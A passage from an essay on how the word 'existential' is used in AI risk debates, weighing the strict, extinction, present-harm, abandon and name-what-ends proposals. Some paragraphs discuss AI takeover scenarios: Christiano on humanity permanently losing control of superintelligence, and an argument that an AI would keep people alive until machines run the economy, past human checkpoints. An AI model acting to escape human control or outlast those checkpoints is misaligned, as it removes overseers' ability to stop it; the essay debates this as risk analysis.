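A strict definition needn't harm the people it leaves out if another law protects them. The deepfake victim loses nothing by falling outside SB 53, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers her. The claims staff are worse off because they fall outside every definition of catastrophe and other laws give them little protection. The European rules on dismissing workers by algorithm are a year away and wouldn't stop an employer from replacing them, and American law entitles them to little more than two months' notice. Union leaders who call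 AI existential for their members may be using the word loosely, but they are right that few of these laws were written for those workers.

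## Proposals for how the word should be used

People disagree about how to use the word "existential". Some want to reserve it for the strict sense, and others prefer to say "extinction". Some want to extend it to people whom AI is harming now, and some critics want it used much less. Another option is to allow any of these uses as long as speakers name what they think could cease to exist.

One can judge each proposal by asking four questions:

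- Does it match ordinary English?
- Does it separate harms that people can recover from and harms that they can't?
- Is it fair to people whom AI is already harming?
- Could a legislator apply it?

### Banning the word to see what disagreement remains

Some arguments are only about what a word means. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recalls an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man has gone round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He has if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

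Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and its synonyms, then looking for a sentence the two sides still disagree about whose resolution would help settle the original dispute. If they find one, they should argue about that instead, and if they can't, the dispute was probably only verbal. The test can fail for very basic words such as "good", because the language may have no other way to express the idea. "Existential" doesn't have this problem, since there are plenty of other ways to say that something might end.

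Suppose a campaigner says that disinformation is an existential threat to democracy, and a philosopher denies it. "Threat" has to go as well, because it hides how likely the harm is. The two might respond to the restatements like this:

| Restatement | Campaigner | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation leads many voters to believe false things about candidates. | Agrees | Agrees |
| There is at least a 10% chance that disinformation will help end free elections in some country within 20 years. | Agrees | Agrees |
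| There is at least a 10% chance that it will help end free elections everywhere, permanently. | Disagrees | Disagrees |

The campaigner and the philosopher do not disagree about disinformation. The campaigner meant something like the sentence about one country, but the philosopher understood the one about the whole world. They would disagree if the philosopher thought voters were too hard to persuade for disinformation to end elections anywhere. In that case, they could start by studying how past democracies ended.

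"Democracy" may need the same treatment. The table replaces it with "free elections", but another campaigner might say that democracy has already ended once voters can't tell true from false, even if they still vote. That campaigner would reject the table's restatements, and the two sides would have to find others.

They might also agree on every sentence in the table and still disagree about whether governments should spend as much on disinformation as on preventing extinction. Their dispute would then be about priorities, though the word had obscured this. Chalmers points out that words such as "torture" and "terrorism" have political power because people's attitude to an act depends on whether they think the word applies. "Existential" has some of the same power, so people can have a reason to argue over it even when they agree about the facts.

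### Keeping the word for permanent losses

The best argument for the strict sense is that permanence changes which precautions make sense. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would get a chance to learn from the error. Other companies could change how they approve payments after the deepfake fraud at Arup, but precautions against extinction or a permanent world dictatorship have to be in place before either happens.

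An existential catastrophe in the strict sense differs from a single death, which is also permanent, because it leaves nobody able to put things right. Elijah Heacock's family can't get him back, but other people could learn from his death and change the law.

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the post for Convergence Analysis, warns that using the term for lesser disasters encourages "concept creep". In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described this process as the gradual widening of words for harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) explains that a word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of harm, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread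 horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

People stretch "existential" horizontally when they apply it to the end of a trade instead of the end of humanity, and vertically when they apply it to damage that the trade would survive. Vertical creep does more to blur the line between recoverable and unrecoverable harm, because the horizontal use still refers to something ending.

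One worry about concept creep is that it makes the worst cases seem less serious. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and the broader concepts seemed less serious. If "existential" works the same way, headlines about the existential crisis of French dressing may make it sound less serious. The studies are less relevant to its use for the fall of a democracy, because that is not a marginal harm.

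Concept creep only partly describes what has happened to "existential", since the political phrase is older than Bostrom's definition. The complaint is fairer about "existential risk", the term he introduced, which the AFL-CIO stretched to cover workers' jobs and rights.

The strongest reply to defenders of the strict sense is that they are imposing jargon on a common word. Dictionary.com describes an existential threat as one to "something's very existence", and its examples include a country, an ideology and a business. Philosophers can define a term however they like in their own papers, but that gives them no authority over how a union leader uses it. The strict sense is also odd English, because it excludes the destruction of a country but can include a world where everyone goes on existing. Even Greaves concedes that another word would ideally be better.

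The strict sense can also sound dismissive. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* specifies that "non-existential" does not mean "not important", but a woman whose abuser is threatening her with deepfakes probably won't know that when she hears the term applied to her situation. Legislators would also find the strict sense hard to use, because no court could measure how much of the value of humanity's future an AI system had put at risk.

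### Saying "extinction" instead

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, advises people to avoid specialist terms. Its guide *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" in place of "existential risk". Only "human extinction" is much of an improvement, because readers may take "worst-case outcomes" to mean anything from a recession to the death of everyone.

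The best argument for the change is that nobody could work out the technical meaning of "existential risk" from the words. Someone who had never read Bostrom would probably guess that the collapse of society counts, even if it was temporary. They probably wouldn't guess that humanity never settling beyond the solar system might count too.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to clarify the terms instead. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes a 2020 podcast in which he described how researchers who feared extinction used to say "AI safety" as a euphemism. Some of them therefore said that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which confused anyone who considered preventing crashes part of safety. Critch uses "existential safety" for preserving humanity's existence and "existential risk" for extinction alone. He calls other very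 large dangers, including some that might be as bad as extinction, "societal-scale risks".

Critch limits "existential risk" to extinction because people can agree on what extinction is much more easily than on which futures would be equally bad. He also doesn't want researchers who study those other futures to waste time arguing about whether their subject qualifies. This is sensible, but it gives the term a narrower meaning than Bostrom's, so readers have to know which author they are reading. Even extinction has unclear cases, since people might disagree about whether humanity had died out if everyone were replaced by a digital copy of their own mind.

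Plain language about extinction can reach a large audience, and readers don't need a definition to understand it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X received more than 110 million views, by the site's count. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him publicly and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

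This is some evidence against a prediction by Trippenbach and colleagues, who had tested messages about AI the year before. They argued that reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public would dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Millions of people evidently did look, but viewing takes little effort, and the count doesn't show how many finished reading or went on to contact a politician.

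Replacing a technical term with a popular one doesn't always make things clearer. AI researchers often give their "p(doom)", their probability of disaster. *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that this could mean the chance that AI kills us within ten years, within two centuries, or if someone builds superintelligence. A commenter on the post found "existential risk" too vague as well. The estimates that Axios collected have the same problem. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is for human extinction, while the 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for things going "really, really badly". These are different events, so comparing the numbers doesn't show whether Amodei thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

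The main objection to "extinction" is that it leaves too much out. Axios also quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment methods, and that "most people could die". If some people survived, humanity would not be extinct, but it would still have permanently lost control. Speakers can include that outcome by saying "human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI", which is longer than "existential risk" but which listeners can understand without help.

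This proposal is also fairer to present victims than the strict sense is. A researcher who talks about extinction doesn't deny that a woman with an abusive partner faces an "existential" danger, and the woman can still use that word herself.

### Extending the word to people AI is harming now

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, is known for showing that face detection software didn't register her Black face until she put on a white mask. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI as an existential risk to our species, she replied that the "x-risk" she worried about was "being excoded", her term for being harmed by AI systems. She gave the example of autonomous weapons that select whom to kill. She also said that people can use AI systems to "kill people slowly", by denying them adequate health care, housing and economic opportunity.

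Buolamwini's argument is strongest when it concerns deaths. Someone who dies because a faulty algorithm denied coverage for treatment has lost everything, and it would be strange to tell the family that the danger was not existential because humanity survived. People who talk only about humanity as a whole can also overlook who is most at risk. Buolamwini's own work began with a system that failed for her but worked for people with lighter skin.

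Concept creep can do some good. Haslam and colleagues point out that when people began to call serious neglect "abuse", they recognised that it needed a remedy. They also cite research in which people with a broader idea of sexual harassment were more likely to think a victim of workplace sexism deserved compensation.

The philosopher Eve Kitsik thinks that arguments over words with widened meanings are mostly about attention. In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025), she rejects the claim that a broad word stops people from seeing differences. Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes but can still tell them apart. By the same reasoning, people could call both a refused insurance claim and human extinction "existential" without confusing the two.

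Kitsik argues that a powerful word can attract time and money by stirring people's emotions, although it can also make them defensive, or by activating a commitment that an institution has already made. A university that has promised to deal with sexual harassment comes under pressure to deal with anything people come to call by that name. Similarly, if refused insurance claims counted as existential risks, an agency with a duty to reduce existential risk would have to look into them. Patients might benefit, but unless the agency's budget grew, it would have less to spend on preventing extinction. People who agree on all the facts can still reasonably disagree about whether that would be a good trade.

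Buolamwini's definition is too broad, because "being harmed" covers much more than being killed. If a biased program rejects someone for a job, that person has been excoded, but may find another job the following week. Some of these harms can also be partly reversed. Buolamwini mentions that Facebook deleted a billion faceprints, the data it used to recognise faces, around the time of a $650 million settlement. Her examples of autonomous weapons and slow deaths fit the word "existential" far better than her general definition does.

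Critics of loose usage can also say that if "existential" alarms people because it makes them think of human extinction, using it for the loss of a job causes more alarm than the facts justify. One answer is that the phrase was already frightening when politicians used it about the survival of Israel, before philosophers adopted it, so the strict sense benefits from earlier associations too. But present victims also have strong arguments that don't depend on the word. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously because of what sexual deepfakes do to people, and a legislator who wants to help patients can write rules about refused treatment without deciding whether it is existential.

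### Giving up the word

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argue in detail against treating extinction by AI as a global priority. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe us out, but consider it extremely unlikely. They worry that planning for it would take attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers.

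Their most original argument is about how species die out. One species causes the extinction of another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs, so a superintelligent one would have good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the data centres. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would give people a "checkpoint" to see the danger and stop.

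This is a reasonable argument that an AI acting alone couldn't suddenly do without people. It is weaker if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, companies can make money by passing each checkpoint. A terrorist also doesn't need an automated mine to release a virus designed with AI. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023, and Axios later reported large advances in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research in the year to September 2026. Faster software gives people less time between some of the checkpoints, even though it doesn't build factories by itself.

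Richards and colleagues keep the word, calling climate change "perhaps even existential" and a large asteroid strike a "known existential risk". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender object more directly to the term "existential risk", which they call fearmongering. So does Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, which advises readers to "look under the hood" when someone uses the term about advanced AI.

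By Chalmers's test, banning the word "existential" would settle little. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, while Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Both sides can state these views without the word, so they would disagree just as much if it were banned.

Giving up the word "existential" would cause legislators few problems, since most AI laws already do without it. But people might then also stop asking which harms are irreversible. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that doomsday risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms. It would be equally wrong to stop talking about doomsday risks because of present harms.

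### Naming what could end

In *Runner-up Word of the Year* (2019), Eric Holdeman noticed that people who call something an "existential threat" usually say what it threatens. The most permissive proposal is to let people use "existential" in any sense, provided they say what is threatened.

When Grist asked the climate scientist Daniel Swain about climate change, he specified what it threatens. He didn't consider it an existential threat to humanity or to life on Earth, but he did consider it one to "specific demographics of people and to specific species and ecosystems", and said that this should concern us greatly. A reader can check each claim separately, and agree about coral reefs while disagreeing about people.

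This proposal fits ordinary English better than any of the others, and it lets Buolamwini and Bostrom both keep using the word. Speakers need to add only a few words, and the proposal is hard to apply to just one common usage. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* describes a danger that is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", because it concerns what it means to be human. It isn't obvious what would cease to exist in that case, so the speaker would have to explain.

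However, naming the thing under threat doesn't show that its end would be bad. The police are an existential threat to a swindler's business, but closing that business would be good. Dictionary.com quotes a report that Mark Zuckerberg called Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up Facebook an "existential" threat. The plan may well have threatened the existence of the company in its current form, but Warren thought that breaking it up would be good.

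Speakers who call something an existential threat should name what is threatened, explain what would count as its end, and say whether anyone could reverse it. The phrase "an existential threat to democracy in Hungary" names what is threatened, but it could mean that democracy would be gone for four years or for ever. A campaigner might instead say, "Disinformation could help end free elections in this country, and it might take decades to get them back." This sentence doesn't need the word "existential" because it already contains everything the word was supposed to convey.

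### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Matches ordinary English? | Separates recoverable from unrecoverable harm? | Fair to present victims? | Usable by a legislator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strict sense | No | Yes, for humanity as a whole | Can sound dismissive | Hardly |
| Say "extinction" | Yes | Misses permanent losses that people survive | Yes, if their harms get attention too | Yes, as a definition |
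| Extend it to present harms | Yes for deaths, less so for other harms | No | Yes | Only with a list of harms |
| Give it up | No, people will go on using it | Only if other words do so | Yes, if their harms get attention too | Yes |
| Name what could end | Yes | Only if speakers also say whether it could return | Yes | Only with further definitions |

For speeches and journalism, the best choice is to name what could end and say whether it could come back. This takes only a sentence and works equally well for a trade, a democracy and the human species. Its main weakness is that headline writers cut words, as they did with Harris's speech, so anyone who means extinction should say "extinction".

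Researchers can reasonably keep the strict sense in papers that define it, because they need a term that covers both extinction and permanent dictatorship. Legislators need something a court can check, such as a number of deaths or what an AI system can do. If they want a law to deal specifically with permanent harm, they will have to write permanence into the definition, since a threshold of 50 deaths doesn't distinguish between recoverable and permanent disasters.
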